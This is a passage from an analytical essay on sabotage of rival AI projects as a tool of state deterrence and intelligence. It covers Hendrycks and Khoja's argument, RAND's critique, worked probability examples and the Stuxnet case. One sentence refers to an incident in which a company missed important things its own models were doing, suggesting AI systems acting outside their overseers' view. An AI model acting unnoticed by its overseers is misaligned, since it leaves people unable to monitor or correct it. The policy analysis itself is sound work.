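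In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to several critics, arguing that a rival doesn't need an exact measurement of capability. They say the main danger sign would be a project handing AI research over to large numbers of AI systems. Spies should be able to learn of this because many people would know and AI companies guard their secrets poorly. The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. It showed that a leading company's systems were insecure, but also that the company had missed important things its models were doing.

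Sabotage can also be hard to recognize and attribute. Training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, so a target might mistake sabotage for a fault. It would then learn nothing about its rival's capabilities and would not be deterred from trying again. If it suspected sabotage, it might blame the wrong country. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a state in a confrontation could blame its opponent for an operation that a third party carried out.

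A saboteur can solve this problem by admitting what it did, but then it gives up the protection of secrecy. Kostyuk and Zhukov describe the same trade-off for cyber attacks in general: deniability helps an attacker avoid retaliation but makes its threats and promises less credible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's ladder is a partial solution, because if states explain in advance what would provoke sabotage, a target may understand why its project failed even if nobody claims responsibility. But the target would still have to be sure that the failure was not an accident.

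In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy institute, doubt that this proposal is analogous to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas the proposal depends on a willingness to attack first. A state could not be sure of stopping a project spread over many sites, and strikes on a nuclear power's territory could start a much larger war.

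Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that states would begin with limited cyber attacks and rarely need to go further. They argue that a state that feared for its survival would consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so it is safer to discuss the rules beforehand. That is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it doesn't show that sabotage would stay limited. For that, the rivals would have to agree on which acts counted as limited, and they might not agree on how close the targeted project was to success.

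### What a sabotage attempt measures

The result of a sabotage attempt depends mainly on the target's security and the attacker's reach. Suppose an attempt succeeds 70 percent of the time against a poorly guarded project and 20 percent of the time against a well-guarded one. If the attacker initially thinks the project is equally likely to be either, a success raises its estimate of the chance that the project is poorly guarded from 50 to 78 percent. But if a project's security is unrelated to how useful its AI would be in a war, the success doesn't change the attacker's estimate of its rival's military strength.

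Strong rivals might be somewhat better at security. Suppose 60 percent of strong rivals guard their projects well, compared with 40 percent of weak ones. A successful operation would lower the attacker's belief that the rival is strong from 0.50 to 0.44, and a failed one would raise it to 0.55. Neither change would affect the uninformed side's offer in the two-type example.

An attacker with enough access to sabotage a rival's AI project could often learn more about its capability by staying hidden than by damaging it. The attacker might read internal test results, identify unreleased models and find out how the army planned to use them. Sabotage could expose the intruder and end that access.

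Successful sabotage also changes the balance of power it was supposed to measure. In the earlier two-period example, the prize is worth 1 in each period, and a war costs each side 0.1 once. Suppose that without sabotage, the attacker would win a war in either period with probability 0.4. Fighting in the first period would then be worth 0.7 to it, and its rival could offer more. If sabotage raises the attacker's chance to 0.8 in the first period, but the rival will recover by the second, fighting immediately is worth 1.5 to the attacker and waiting is worth at most 1.3. The attacker therefore has a reason to start a war that neither side would have fought without the sabotage.

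The attacker may not know how far the balance has shifted. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere, and the target can hide its losses, or exaggerate them to discourage another attack.

### What Stuxnet revealed

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of one state sabotaging another's strategic technology. The worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, infected the control systems at Iran's Natanz plant and disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 uranium-enrichment centrifuges. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

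Nobody detected the Stuxnet worm for 17 months. It damaged the centrifuges gradually and hid the damage from the plant's operators, so Iran knew that machines were failing but not that another country was responsible. Axelrod and Iliev think the worm's makers used it as soon as they could because they expected its methods to stop working before long. The makers wanted to delay the enrichment programme, not to find out how strong Iran was.

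The attackers learned that they could reach the heavily guarded plant at Natanz and deceive its operators, but not how Iran would fight a war or whether its leaders would build a bomb once they could. They had to know a great deal about the plant before they could damage it, so most of the useful information came from earlier spying. International inspectors were counting the centrifuges there, which helped outsiders estimate the damage, but AI projects have no comparable inspectors.

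The worm then spread by accident beyond the plant, and people all over the world could study it. Within weeks, software companies repaired the flaws it used. Its discovery warned operators of power stations and factories in many countries that somebody could sabotage their control systems too. The discovery probably also strengthened the American reputation for skill in cyber operations, which may discourage some attackers. But American officials had not meant to reveal the worm, and it set a precedent for industrial sabotage.

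Axelrod and Iliev estimate that the attack delayed Iran's programme by about six months, and that Iran repaired the damage within two. A similar delay could matter more in AI, where leading models improve so quickly that a project stalled for six months would fall well behind. This makes sabotage a more tempting way to slow a rival, but it doesn't help an attacker measure the rival's strength any better.

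The table compares cyber operations and sabotage as ways of learning about a rival's AI.

| | Cyber operation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | The attacker's skill at breaking in and the target's skill at defence. It shows AI's share of the work only to someone with the records. | The project's security and the attacker's reach. It shows almost nothing about how the AI would perform in a war. |
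| Who learns | The attacker at once, the target if it notices, and others if somebody publishes the details. | The attacker in part, the target if it can rule out an accident, and everyone if the method escapes, as Stuxnet did. |
| How reliable the evidence is | Fairly good for hacking skill, but weak for military strength. A quiet period proves little. | Poor for military strength, because success depends on security and changes the balance of power. |
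| What it costs | The method may stop working once the target discovers it, and the target may blame the wrong country. | The attacker may lose its access and provoke retaliation, or gain a brief advantage that tempts it to start a war. |
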